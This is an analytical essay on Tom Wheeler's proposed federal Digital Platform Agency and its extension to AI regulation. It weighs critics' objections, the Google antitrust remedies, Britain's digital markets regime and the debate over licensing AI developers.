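# Tom Wheeler's proposal for a federal digital and AI regulator, and the case against it

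## Why Wheeler wants a new regulator

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has argued since 2020 that Congress should create a federal agency to oversee the largest digital companies, and since 2023 that the same agency should oversee artificial intelligence (AI). Several agencies and the courts now share this work, mostly under statutes that Congress wrote before the internet existed. Wheeler thinks this leaves the companies to make their own rules. His critics think that competition and existing law already constrain the companies, and that a new regulator would do more harm than good.

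Wheeler came to regulation from industry. He led the cable and wireless industries' trade associations, and Axios' *Ex-FCC chief* (2018) described him as the industries' top lobbyist in the years when they came to accept federal rules. He also helped start several communications companies, according to *Tom Wheeler*, a profile by the Brookings think tank, where he is a visiting fellow. He is also a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. When he joined the FCC under Barack Obama, activists expected him to side with his old clients. Instead, he put through rules on privacy, cybersecurity and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. His successor under Donald Trump rolled them back, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's profile *Tom Wheeler* (2021).

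The FCC is an independent commission run jointly by several members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for fixed terms. This arrangement is meant to limit the White House's influence over its decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the same form and polices unfair competition and deceptive practices across most of the economy. The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce antitrust law, which forbids firms to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means, but the government has to sue and prove its case. Lawyers call such enforcement ex post because it follows the harm. An ex ante rule sets standards of conduct in advance for every firm it covers. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

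### From railways to platforms

Wheeler argues in *Placing a visible hand on the digital revolution* (2020) that innovators, who see what others do not yet see, write the first rules of a new industry. He accepts this, but says government has to set limits when those rules infringe on other people's rights, as it did for American industry in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Wheeler argues that Washington has never set such limits for digital platforms, so a handful of companies decide how much personal data they collect and on what terms others may reach their users.

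Wheeler doubts that competition alone will limit the companies, for economic reasons he explains most fully in an early 2021 Brookings policy brief, *A focused federal agency is necessary to oversee Big Tech*. A company can burn a ton of coal only once, but it can reuse the same data and produce new data each time. Serving one more user costs almost nothing. Some services, such as social networks, also have network effects, meaning they become more valuable to each user as more people join. A firm that gets ahead therefore tends to get further ahead, until the market "tips" towards a single supplier. The firm can give its service away, which attracts more users and leaves a newcomer no price to undercut, and it can charge monopoly prices to businesses that want to reach those users.

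Wheeler's case also rests on the speed of technological change. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020), in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S*, pointed out that the telephone took 125 years to connect a billion people and Android phones less than six. Regulators of railways or telephones could wait until a problem was large and obvious, but regulators who wait now will arrive after the market has settled. In a podcast interview, *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that the country went through even greater technological change between the late nineteenth century and 1960. Wheeler agreed about the amount of change but said it had come more slowly, since electricity needed some 40 years to reach the shop floor. However, his figures measure adoption, and fast adoption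 also helps newcomers grow. The speed argument therefore shows that slow remedies will come late, but not that a market leader will keep its lead.

Wheeler argues that existing law is slow in the same way. The FTC has limited power to write general rules, so it mostly proceeds against one company for one kind of abuse. Antitrust suits take years. Wheeler and two colleagues cite the government's case against American Express, which was filed in October 2010 and ended at the Supreme Court in June 2018. Even a victory would do little about privacy or misinformation. In Brookings' *The need for regulation of big tech beyond antitrust*, the three called antitrust a blunt instrument, though they want to keep it and add a regulator.

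Wheeler argues that digital platforms need their own agency, a Digital Platform Agency (DPA) that would develop conduct rules together with industry, rather than an FTC with more power. He says that agencies develop habits, as do the courts and congressional committees that supervise them, and that the FTC already has to oversee funeral directors, robocalls and the labelling of hockey pucks. He also cites precedent. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission for the railways in 1887. It gave radio to the Department of Commerce and Labor in 1912, moved broadcasting to a Federal Radio Commission in 1927, and in 1934 created the FCC, which also took over telephones and telegraphs.

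The precedents show that Congress often answers a new technology with a new agency, but they are weaker evidence that the agencies worked well. Wheeler writes in *Rebalancing the public and private interest, a regulatory opportunity* that farmers founded the Grange to resist the railways in 1867, waited 20 years for a commission, and then waited almost 20 more before it had real powers of enforcement. The history of his net neutrality rule at the FCC also shows that an expert agency with clear authority can fail to produce a settled rule. He recounts in *Demanding an Open Internet* that the commission adopted the rule in 2015 by three votes to two, with the Republicans opposed. An appeals court upheld it in June 2016, and a commission under new leadership repealed it in December 2017.

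### *Techlash* and the Gilded Age

Wheeler gathered these arguments in a book, *Techlash: Who Makes the Rules in the Digital Gilded Age?*, which Brookings published in October 2023. He argues that today's platform owners hold a position like that of the industrial barons in the late nineteenth century, and that the public has to rein them in by similar political means but with different regulatory tools. In *How Our Last Gilded Age Can Help Us Thrive Today*, Wheeler lists the parallels: huge monopolies, ruined local businesses, extreme disparities of wealth and rampant fake news. He compares the financier J. P. Morgan's remark that men who own property can do what they want with it to Mark Zuckerberg's "Move fast and break things", and takes both to mean "we make the rules". Antitrust laws, new agencies and safety laws eventually restrained the barons, and the economy kept growing.

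Wheeler's comparison with the Gilded Age supports his claim that an elected government can restrain powerful companies without wrecking them, which gives him a reason to create an agency. But he also insists that the digital economy is not a "fourth industrial revolution", and that the old agencies became rigid because they copied the top-down management of the factories they oversaw. Their history is therefore a warning about how to run a new agency, and it offers no example of the flexible regulator he has in mind.

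Reviewers of *Techlash* found Wheeler's diagnosis convincing but had doubts about what would follow from it. Kirkus Reviews praised the plan, but questioned whether public distrust of the companies would turn into organised pressure for regulation and saw no politician ready to play Theodore Roosevelt's part. Publishers Weekly (2023) judged Wheeler persuasive on why technology executives cannot regulate themselves and his recommendations "somewhat unspecific".

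### Do digital markets correct themselves?

Adam Thierer and Trace Mitchell, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, responded to the DPA proposal in September 2020 with *No New Tech Bureaucracy*, published in RealClearPolicy. Their central objection is that firms that dominate digital markets do not stay dominant. Facebook displaced Myspace, which had displaced Friendster, and Google displaced Yahoo, which had displaced AOL. Antitrust officials investigated Blockbuster's market power before it collapsed in competition with Netflix, and Uber and Airbnb disrupted the taxi and hotel businesses. Thierer and Mitchell also use Wheeler's own figure against him, that 52 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies of 2000 no longer exist, and note that by 2019 Apple, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) had replaced firms such as GE and Cisco among the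 world's most valuable.

Not all of these examples show that a dominant digital platform can be displaced. Taxi firms and hotels were not digital platforms, and Apple passed GE in market value without taking its customers. Social networks and search engines are a better test, but there the latest winners are two of the firms Wheeler wants to regulate, and neither has been displaced. Wheeler put Google's share of search queries at 92 per cent in *Big Tech won. Now what?* (Brookings, 2023). A firm may keep a high share by being better, so the figure does not prove that competitors are shut out. Wheeler and colleagues therefore rely on a 2019 report by a committee of scholars at the University of Chicago, which concluded that the market was unlikely to correct itself quickly, partly because an incumbent can use its monopoly profits to buy the newcomer that might have replaced it.

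The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta found that the company had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. He restated that finding in a later *Memorandum Opinion*. Google's long dominance therefore owed something to its conduct as well as its quality. The displacement that Thierer and Mitchell had expected in their essay five years earlier had still not reached search when Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025. He wrote that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and that no new competitor had entered, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*.

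Mehta did see a possible challenger in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He wrote that such technologies "may yet prove to be game changers". Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reported that he thought chatbots were not yet close to replacing Google search but treated their rise as a reason to let the market work. No witness at the liability trial had called them a near-term threat, but the first witness at the remedies hearing focused on them. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* quotes that passage and treats the ruling as evidence that competition has returned.

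Thierer and Mitchell can fairly say that this is how displacement happens, because the threat came from a new kind of product and the court's view of how near it was changed between the liability trial and the remedies hearing. But Mehta did not rely on that threat alone. According to *Antitrust Alert*, a summary by the consultancy FGS Global, he extended his order to Google's own generative AI products so that the company could not repeat there what it had done in search. This suggests he was not confident that the market would correct itself.

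Wheeler expects AI to concentrate as the internet did. At a Brookings panel in December 2025, he said that three companies control two-thirds of the cloud computing capacity in the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). He is not quoted naming the companies or a source. The article's subheading gives the figure as two-thirds of "AI compute", which is a different quantity because cloud data centres also run websites, payrolls and databases, and some AI developers own machines that they do not rent out. If Wheeler's figure is right, a new AI company may take users from Google and still depend for its computing on one of three companies, any of which may also be a competitor. That is a good reason to worry about access to computing power, but it does not show that the market for AI models has tipped.

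### Whether existing enforcers are enough

Thierer and Mitchell also object that the Justice Department and the FTC already police competition. They argue that an agency that could order firms to deal with their rivals would in effect hold antitrust powers. If the old agencies are as outdated as Wheeler thinks, they say, Congress should trim them before adding more. They see acting after the harm as a strength of American law, because it presumes a new product innocent until someone proves otherwise.

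Both camps can cite the Google cases. Government lawyers won twice, first over search and then over the software that places advertisements on web pages, so existing law does reach dominant platforms. But they did not get the break-ups they wanted. Mehta ended Google's exclusive agreements but let it keep paying for distribution and keep its Chrome browser, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but also refused a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) considered both outcomes far too mild for the offences. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

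Wheeler predicted much of this when the search suit began, in *The Antitrust Suit Against Google Won't End the Abuses of Big Tech* (2020). The delay supports his case better than the mild remedies do, because his own plan relies on conduct rules rather than break-ups. According to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), Mehta issued his final judgment in December 2025, with remedies that run for six years. Both sides appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that they had asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, more than six years after the suit was filed. Working one company at a time, the two courts ordered data-sharing with rival search engines and more open advertising tools, which comes close to the access duty that Wheeler would impose in advance.

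One advantage of the delay was that it let Mehta take account of AI. A regulator writing rules for search in 2021 would have written them for a market that was about to change. Wheeler would reply that his agency could revise its rules faster than a court can rehear a case. That is plausible, but the kind of agency he proposes has no track record.

Thierer and Mitchell also warn that incumbents easily capture technical agencies and use them to keep newcomers out. In Brookings' *Time for a new digital regulatory authority* (2022), Wheeler called this charge silly, because a government unable to regulate already serves the companies as well as a captured regulator would. That answers the fear that a captured agency would do nothing, but not the worse possibility that it would write rules only the largest companies can afford to follow. In the same article, Wheeler welcomes support for a new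 agency from Microsoft's president and from Zuckerberg, which would alarm anyone worried about capture. His proposal contains a better answer, which is that the rules would fall mainly on dominant firms, so a start-up would have few to obey.

Thierer and Mitchell compare rules set in advance to a permission slip for innovators, but the 2020 proposal rejects prior approval as unsuited to fast-moving technology. Wheeler, in turn, overstates his case when he says no one has proposed making companies ask permission to innovate. Thierer and Mitchell mention an academic plan for an "FDA for Algorithms", and the Food and Drug Administration approves new drugs before companies may sell them.

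### The European comparison

Thierer and Mitchell argue that the DPA proposal amounts to "Let's Be More Like Europe", and that "heavy-handed" rules there have decimated entrepreneurs. They give no figures for the harm to entrepreneurs. Their example is Europe's data protection authorities, which enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Europe had fewer large technology companies than the United States long before then, so a fair test would compare new products or start-up investment before and after 2018 with the same figures for a market the law did not reach. Wheeler gives another reason for this gap, which is that American firms could develop their products in a uniform market of 325 million consumers.

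A clear finding that the GDPR reduced innovation would not settle the argument over the DPA. The GDPR governs personal data and binds small companies as well as large ones. Wheeler's agency would concentrate on dominant firms and would also open their services to rivals, so a small app developer might not face the kind of burden the GDPR imposes, and might even benefit. The European experience is most relevant to his proposed privacy rules.

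The EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers only the dominant platforms it classes as "gatekeepers", is a closer parallel, but the European Commission had not yet proposed it when Thierer and Mitchell wrote. In the 2024 interview with Frazier and colleagues, Wheeler praised it and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, because both laws state the behaviour that regulators expect and leave companies to show how they meet it. The charge that he wants American regulation to be more like Europe's has therefore become fairer. He offered no figures either on how those laws have affected investment or new products.

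## The Digital Platform Agency proposed in 2020

Wheeler set out his fullest design for a regulator in a paper published in August 2020 with Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman at the Shorenstein Center, a media and politics research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School. Verveer was the government's first lead counsel in the antitrust case that broke up AT&T, and Kimmelman is a consumer advocate who once worked in the Justice Department's antitrust division. The three described concepts and left the statutory wording for later. Axios reported in *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* that they wanted something similar to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders. Axios thought Congress would probably take up the idea only if Democrats won the White House and both chambers that autumn.

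### A new commission and two old duties

The DPA would be an independent commission like the FCC, with three members serving staggered five-year terms. No more than two could belong to the same party, and one would chair the agency. Wheeler and colleagues want commissioners with proven experience managing digital technology, and they object to the habit of giving such posts to former congressional staff who lack it. The agency would employ engineers, computer scientists and economists as well as lawyers. It would also use machine learning, because human inspectors could not keep up with the decisions platforms' algorithms make.

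Congress would enact two broad duties and leave the agency to turn them into specific rules. Both come from the common law, which judges have built up case by case. The duty of care requires a company to anticipate and reduce the harm its product or service may cause. Railway companies, for example, had to allow for the risk that hot cinders from their locomotives would set fire to barns and hayricks. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo held the carmaker responsible for a faulty wooden wheel, although another company had made the wheel. A digital platform would have to look for privacy and security risks when it designs a product, and hold users' data in trust. At present companies mostly ask users to consent to whatever they do with the data, which Wheeler and his two co-authors think wrongly puts the burden on users.

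The duty to deal requires a firm that controls an essential service to give others access without discrimination. Ferrymen had to carry everyone who wanted to cross, and tavern keepers had to feed hungry travellers. Congress applied the same duty to telegraph operators in the Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860, which required them to send messages impartially and in the order they received them. Today the duty would require a dominant platform to let rival services connect to it and let users take their data elsewhere, and would limit how far the platform may favour its own products. An online marketplace that also sells its own goods, for instance, can study other retailers' sales data to decide which of their products to copy.

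Wheeler and colleagues contrast this with utility-style regulation, the detailed control of prices, methods and approvals that governments once applied to telephone and power companies. The DPA would focus on the result it wants and let the company decide how to achieve it.

### Which companies the duties would bind

The duty to deal would bind only platforms that the agency finds "systemically important". The term comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial stability, where it describes firms whose failure could cripple the system around them, even if the firms are not massive. For platforms, the agency would ask whether network effects, economies of scale, control of data and similar factors give a company "bottleneck" power. Under the definition that Wheeler and colleagues take from the University of Chicago report, a bottleneck exists where consumers mostly rely on one provider,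 so that other firms cannot reach them at a tolerable cost without it. A phone that accepts apps from only one store creates a bottleneck for app developers, but an online store does not create one for sellers if its shoppers routinely compare several stores.

The comparison with banks is loose. Regulators worry about a large bank because its collapse would hurt everyone else. A dominant platform is a problem even when it is doing well, because other firms cannot avoid it, so the bottleneck test is the one that matters for platforms.

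The proposal is less clear about whom the duty of care would bind. The three authors aim it at values such as privacy that other laws leave unprotected, and they complain of data abuses by platforms of all sizes. But they also describe both duties as obligations for systemically important platforms, and want the agency to spare small companies. Kimmelman was clearer in an earlier paper of his own, *Key Elements and Functions of a New Digital Regulatory Agency*. He wrote that limits on collecting data must apply broadly to work, while rules against discrimination need to bind only powerful firms. On that reading, a start-up that handles personal data would have more rules to obey than Wheeler's emphasis on dominant firms suggests.

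### Enforcement and the existing agencies

The DPA could impose fines and issue injunctions against companies that broke the statute or the agency's rules. It could also demand written answers, subpoena documents and testimony, and penalise anyone who gave it inadequate or inaccurate information. People who believed a violation had harmed them would have three years to bring a claim, either in federal court or before the agency.

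The FTC and the Justice Department would keep all their powers. The DPA would advise them on mergers and investigations involving platforms, and would monitor companies that were under court orders. Kimmelman had earlier wanted the new agency to review and block mergers itself. Under his plan, a platform with bottleneck power would have had to show that each of its acquisitions, however small, benefited society. The joint paper gives the agency only an advisory role in mergers, so the DPA could not stop a dominant platform from buying a future competitor, even though the three authors cite such purchases as a reason the market will not correct itself.

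### How the Code Council would write a rule

The DPA would usually make rules through behavioral codes, sets of conduct rules that industry helps draft and that become binding once the agency approves them. A Code Council would draft the codes but could only recommend them to the agency. Half its members would represent industry and half the public, and all would have expertise in digital technology and its effects. They would serve three-year terms and meet at least monthly, and the chair would alternate each year between industry and public members.

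A small social network, for example, could petition for a code, complaining that people will not join because they cannot bring their contacts and photographs from a dominant network. The Council or the agency could also start the process by majority vote. Wheeler and colleagues cite a successful precedent, the FCC rule that lets customers keep their telephone number when they change carrier. That rule required substantial re-engineering of networks, and social data is harder to move than a number.

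Once the agency voted to open a consultation, the Council would have up to six months to gather evidence and propose a code. It would have to decide what data belongs to the user, since a contact list or a conversation also contains information about other people. It would also have to choose between a single download and a continuous feed, set a common technical format, and decide who pays and what security checks the receiving company must pass. The checks would have to be strict enough to stop fraudsters from collecting the data, but not so strict that the dominant network could use them to keep competitors out.

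The Council would also have to decide how much the duty requires. Kimmelman distinguishes a tool that helps people find friends who have already joined the new network from one that lets them exchange messages with friends who have not. The first is easier to build, but only the second does much to weaken the network effect that keeps people on the old network, because it lets them leave without losing contact with those who stay.

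The Council would send its recommendation to the agency within six months of the case opening, with minority reports if members disagreed. The public would then have up to three months to comment, after which the commissioners would vote to adopt the code, reject it or amend it line by line, and publish their reasons. The commissioners would have no deadline for this last stage.

The agency could also bypass the Council, publish its own proposal and take comments for up to six months, though it could not normally adopt such a rule in less than six months. Working with the Council can take nine months before the agency's own review begins, so it is not clearly faster than acting alone. Its benefit would have to come from better technical rules and less resistance from the companies. The threat that the agency will act alone is meant to give industry a reason to cooperate. Neither timetable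 includes deciding which networks are systemically important, which would have to happen before a duty to deal could bind any of them.

### The precedents for jointly written codes

Wheeler and colleagues stress that industries have long written rules that governments then enforce. In 1895 sprinkler manufacturers and insurers met in Boston because sprinklers and pipes had no common standard. Their meeting led to the National Fire Protection Association, which now has more than 275 codes and standards, many of which governments have made law. The power industry founded the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, and its policies were only voluntary until the 2003 Northeast blackout. Congress then required mandatory standards, and federal energy regulators gave NERC the job of writing and enforcing them.

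The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) resembles the Code Council more closely. It is a private body that oversees stockbrokers and proposes rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews after public comment. The three authors acknowledge that this supervision has been uneven. A review by Congress's audit office found that the SEC's oversight had varied and needed to improve.

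Wheeler had also helped the wireless industry write a consumer code meant to show that it did not need regulation, and found that seeking consensus gave every company a veto. Years later, as FCC chairman, he pressed the industry to add a provision on unlocking phones so that customers could use them on a competitor's network. The large companies complied, but others did not. Wheeler and his co-authors conclude that the least willing companies limit what a voluntary code can achieve, so they want the DPA to enforce its codes.

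Even with enforcement, another difference remains, because most of these codes solved problems that the companies shared. A sprinkler manufacturer gains from standard pipes, and a power company suffers when a neighbouring grid fails, but a dominant social network gains nothing by making it easier for users to leave.

UK Open Banking is a better test because it required companies to help their competitors. In 2016, after a voluntary scheme had failed, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Britain's nine largest banks to create and pay for a body that would set common standards for sharing customers' data. The CMA appointed a trustee to oversee the work. By mid-2020, almost 200 outside companies had permission to use the system and 70 were operating, according to Wheeler and colleagues. Another 90 banks followed the standards even though the order did not cover them.

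This shows that a regulator can get incumbents to build tools for their rivals if it first orders them to share. It also complicates the promise to regulate results and leave the methods to companies. The EU told its banks what to achieve but not how, and the three authors report that no common technical standards emerged. A code on moving social data would likewise have to prescribe formats and security checks. Industry experts would help write them, but the code would be more detailed than "light-touch" suggests.

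### What Britain's Digital Markets Unit has done

Wheeler and colleagues also cited the UK's plan for a Digital Markets Unit inside the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to enforce a conduct code for powerful platforms. The unit gained statutory powers in January 2025. The CMA can now designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then impose conduct requirements on it. By September 2026 it had made three designations, covering search and mobile platforms (CMA, 2026).

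The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, consulted on a package of requirements early in 2026 and imposed three of them that June. One lets publishers keep their content out of AI features in Google's search results, and another requires fair ranking. The third resembles the social network example, because it makes a tool that Google already offered voluntarily for transferring search data a legal requirement. Verdict reported that Google had three months to comply with the data transfer rule and six months for the ranking rule.

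Other work is unfinished. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* describes the commitments the CMA obtained from Apple and Google on their mobile platforms. The CMA also turned to the two companies' control of payments inside apps, as Euronews' *UK watchdog moves to break Apple and Google's grip on app payments* (2026) reported in June. A proposal on links to outside payments was still undecided in early November, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Designates Google’s Mobile Platform for Five Years* (2026). The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would extend the regime to Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by February 13, 2027.

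The first binding requirement on Google therefore came about 17 months after the powers took effect, and designation took nine or ten of those months. That is slower than the DPA's timetable suggests but much faster than the American search case. The CMA has also shown some of the flexibility that Wheeler wants. In September 2026 it revised its plan for a screen where users choose their search service, so that AI assistants such as ChatGPT could appear there. It expected to decide by the end of the year.

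It is too early to tell whether any of this has brought more competition. The British regime is also only a partial test of Wheeler's design, because the CMA drafts its own requirements and then consults on them, without a council that draws half its members from industry.

### Spiwak's objections

Lawrence Spiwak, president of the Phoenix Center, a think tank, replied directly to this design in *A Poor Case for a “Digital Platform Agency”* (2021). He argues that the DPA would have almost unchecked power, and would otherwise look much like the agencies its proponents find inadequate. He would rather give the FTC and the Justice Department larger budgets.

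Spiwak objects first that the agency would define its own reach by deciding which firms are systemically important. He thinks it could regulate broadband providers such as AT&T and Comcast as well as platforms, because the FCC called such companies gatekeepers in 2015. He traces the bottleneck test to that FCC decision, but the three authors quote the Chicago report and a British review. He is right that the test is broad, though. Many households buy internet access from one company, and a website can reach them at home only through that company, which fits the definition.

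Wheeler and colleagues answer part of this by saying the DPA should not duplicate the work of sector-specific agencies, but they also ask Congress to keep its duties as general as possible. Kimmelman, by contrast, had earlier recommended that Congress set precise limits on the agency's powers to prevent "regulatory creep" and capture, and perhaps forbid it to regulate prices. That would meet much of the objection, although the agency would still choose which firms to regulate, as the CMA does.

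Spiwak replies that the courts have moved away from the old cases on the duty to deal. A federal appeals court held in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020) that antitrust law imposes no general duty to help competitors. The court recognised one narrow exception, for a firm that ends a profitable arrangement with a rival for no conceivable purpose except to shut the rival out and profit later. Spiwak accuses Wheeler and his two co-authors of refusing to admit that the common law evolves.

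That accusation is wrong. Wheeler and colleagues discuss the Supreme Court's hostile opinion in *Trinko* (2004), expect the present justices to agree with it, and conclude that Congress will have to create the duty by statute. They also cite the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, a leading critic of forced sharing, who accepted that it might work where a regulator already controlled the terms. Rulings on what current antitrust law requires do not prevent Congress from requiring more. But Spiwak is right that "restoring" the common law understates the size of the change. He is also right to ask for detail, since Wheeler and colleagues leave the price and terms of access to the agency.

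Spiwak adds that letting private parties sue over a refusal to deal would bypass the stricter antitrust process and produce a flood of lawsuits. Wheeler and his co-authors say generalist judges are poorly equipped to supervise access to a platform, yet they would let any complainant take such a dispute to a federal court.

The most serious objection to the Code Council is the risk of capture, which also worries people who want tougher regulation. Spiwak expects interest groups to fight over the seats. He thinks future innovators will never get one, and that incumbents will exploit their absence. He quotes Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, who wrote in October 2020 that a new specialised agency would be more likely to be captured and would look stronger while being weaker. Her objection applies to any such agency, whoever drafts its rules. Spiwak also quotes the economist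 Hal Singer, who supports a digital regulator but thinks letting the industry develop the rules is a mistake.

The design has some protection against this. Half the Council would represent the public, its evidence would be open, and the agency could rewrite a bad code or ignore the Council. But Wheeler and colleagues do not say who would appoint the members or how many industry seats would go to small companies. The established firms could therefore hold every industry seat. They would also know the technology better than most of the public members, so they could shape a code's details without winning a vote. The agency is a weak safeguard if the same firms have captured it too, since two of its three commissioners can approve a code. Reserving seats for small competitors and paying for independent technical advice would help, but Teachout's objection to a specialised agency would remain.

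Spiwak is also sceptical of "digital DNA", the proposal's term for the technical expertise and fresh outlook that would set the DPA apart. He says this depends on presidents choosing commissioners wisely, when they often reward donors and party allies. If presidents can choose well for the DPA, they can also do so for the FTC. Commissioners with industry experience may also bring industry loyalties. The proposal's argument about the habits of old agencies is a partial answer, but a new agency would form its own habits, so the advantage would be temporary.

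Finally, Spiwak asks why the FTC could not supervise the Code Council and enforce its codes. Kimmelman conceded at a Brookings event in September 2020 that the FTC had tried this kind of work, but said it had often failed for lack of a "big stick". Spiwak replies that the FTC can refer cases for criminal prosecution, but this is little help when a company breaks a conduct code without committing a crime. Congress could, however, give the FTC stronger enforcement powers. Wheeler and colleagues also cite the FTC's workload and say that Congress restrained the agency whenever it tried to be proactive. More staff could ease the workload, and Congress could restrain a new agency just as easily. Britain gave its new powers to an existing competition authority, which suggests that the powers matter more than a separate agency.

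## Extending the agency to AI, and the dispute over licences

Between April 2023 and February 2024, Wheeler published three articles at Brookings that extend his proposed agency to AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring technology executives were asking Congress to regulate them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted the government to license the most capable AI systems. Wheeler agreed that AI needs standards and a federal agency to enforce them, but he came to oppose licensing, as do the critics of his proposed agency.

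### The plan Wheeler sketched in 2023

Wheeler described how the regulator would handle AI in *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, published by Brookings in April 2023. It would first identify a risk and estimate its size, then agree a behavioural code with industry experts to reduce that risk, and finally penalise companies that broke the code. The obligations would vary with the danger, since AI in an online game can do much less damage than AI that affects national security. He thought trying to slow the technology down was futile.

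Testifying to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed something similar soon after. Nine days after the hearing, however, Altman said OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act. Wheeler concluded that the details would be difficult, and in June he set out three difficulties in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*: the speed of AI development, what to regulate, and who should regulate and how.

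To show how fast AI is moving, Wheeler notes that ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in two months and that OpenAI released a more powerful model, GPT-4, four months after ChatGPT. He says the old agencies imitated Frederick Taylor, the management theorist who wanted factories to enforce one standard method for each job. He thinks this suited industries that changed slowly, but that an AI regulator should work more like a software company and keep revising its rules. Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, thought nobody in government could get AI oversight right and preferred to let the companies set reasonable limits. Wheeler replies that platforms have regulated themselves for 20 years, with poor results for privacy and competition.

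To decide what to regulate, Wheeler sorts harms by how well existing law covers them. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal, whether a person or a machine commits them. A scammer can now imitate a relative's voice from three seconds of recorded speech, but the authorities can prosecute that under existing laws. Congress never dealt with other harms from the platforms, such as the loss of privacy and the concentration of markets. Wheeler expects AI to make these worse, because the companies with the most data and computing power have an advantage in building models. AI may also cause harms that nobody has foreseen, and for these he relies on the duty of care and on openness. Outside researchers would have access to the models, and users would learn when they were dealing with a machine and where its training data came from.

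This is quite a large concession to opponents of a new agency. If existing law covers fraud and discrimination, the case for the agency depends on the other harms. The 2020 proposal already included the problems with privacy and competition, so AI adds only the unforeseen harms to that case, and they are the hardest to write a code for.

Wheeler also changed how the agency would write its codes. It would begin each case by setting a timetable and publishing its own analysis of the harmful conduct and possible remedies, which he compares to a prosecutor's brief. The drafting group would include government experts, some of them from the agency, whereas the Code Council of 2020 had only industry and public members. This should make it harder for companies to steer the discussion, though Wheeler still does not say who would choose the members. After the agency approved a code, an advisory group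 would track its results and report new problems.

### Altman's licence and the lesson of radio

In June 2023 Wheeler still thought some form of licensing might have a role. By February 2024 he had turned against it, in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024). A licence imposes duties on its holders, but it also protects them from competition by excluding everyone else. A newcomer would have to persuade the licensing authority before competing for customers, and large companies have more political influence with that authority. Wheeler called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea", accepting the standards and the agency but rejecting the licence.

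His main evidence is his own experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, including for television, mobile phones, satellites and amateur radio. Broadcast licences were supposed to prevent interference and promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Wheeler says these public duties weakened or disappeared over the years at the industry's urging, while the licences continued to keep competitors out. The holders became quasi-monopolies and used their economic power to gain political power.

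The scarcity of radio frequencies weakens the comparison. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same town, so the FCC has to turn some applicants away, which makes a licence valuable. The government could issue AI licences to everyone who met the standard, as it does with driving licences. Such a licence would still favour companies that can afford lawyers and safety tests, but it would not create a monopoly the way a television licence can.

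The history of broadcasting counts against Wheeler's plan for a specialised regulator at least as strongly as it counts against licensing. The FCC is an independent expert agency, much like the one he wants to create. If broadcasters could weaken the conditions of their FCC licences, AI companies might weaken a behavioral code in the same way.

Wheeler also argues that the government could not enforce an AI licence. The FCC uses vehicles with direction-finding equipment to look for "pirate" radio stations, which broadcast without a licence. One station it closed during his time there was just an ordinary laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would make it just as easy to run AI without a licence. He quotes a claim from a leaked internal Google message that one person with a "beefy laptop" could now do experiments that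 had once taken a large research organisation.

Under Altman's plan, though, most of those users would not be pirates, because he wanted licences only above a certain level of capability. A small model on a laptop would be legal without one. The developers he had in mind need data centres, which are much easier to find than a transmitter in an attic. Wheeler makes a stronger argument when he says that licensing the largest developers would leave everyone else's models unregulated, including those people use to make fake video and audio.

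But his own codes would meet the same difficulty, because an agency that cannot find an anonymous developer to demand a licence cannot enforce a code against that developer either. The agency could still act against a business that used the model to cheat customers, since it would not need to know who had built the model. But it could not make the anonymous developer follow a rule on how to test a model before releasing it.

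Wheeler wants standards for a product's effects instead of licences. His favourite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that giggled when a child touched it. Its electronics gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet an FCC standard. The FCC allowed the toy to work in any way that did not interfere with other users of the spectrum. Building codes similarly require a house to withstand an earthquake without specifying how the carpenter should drive a nail.

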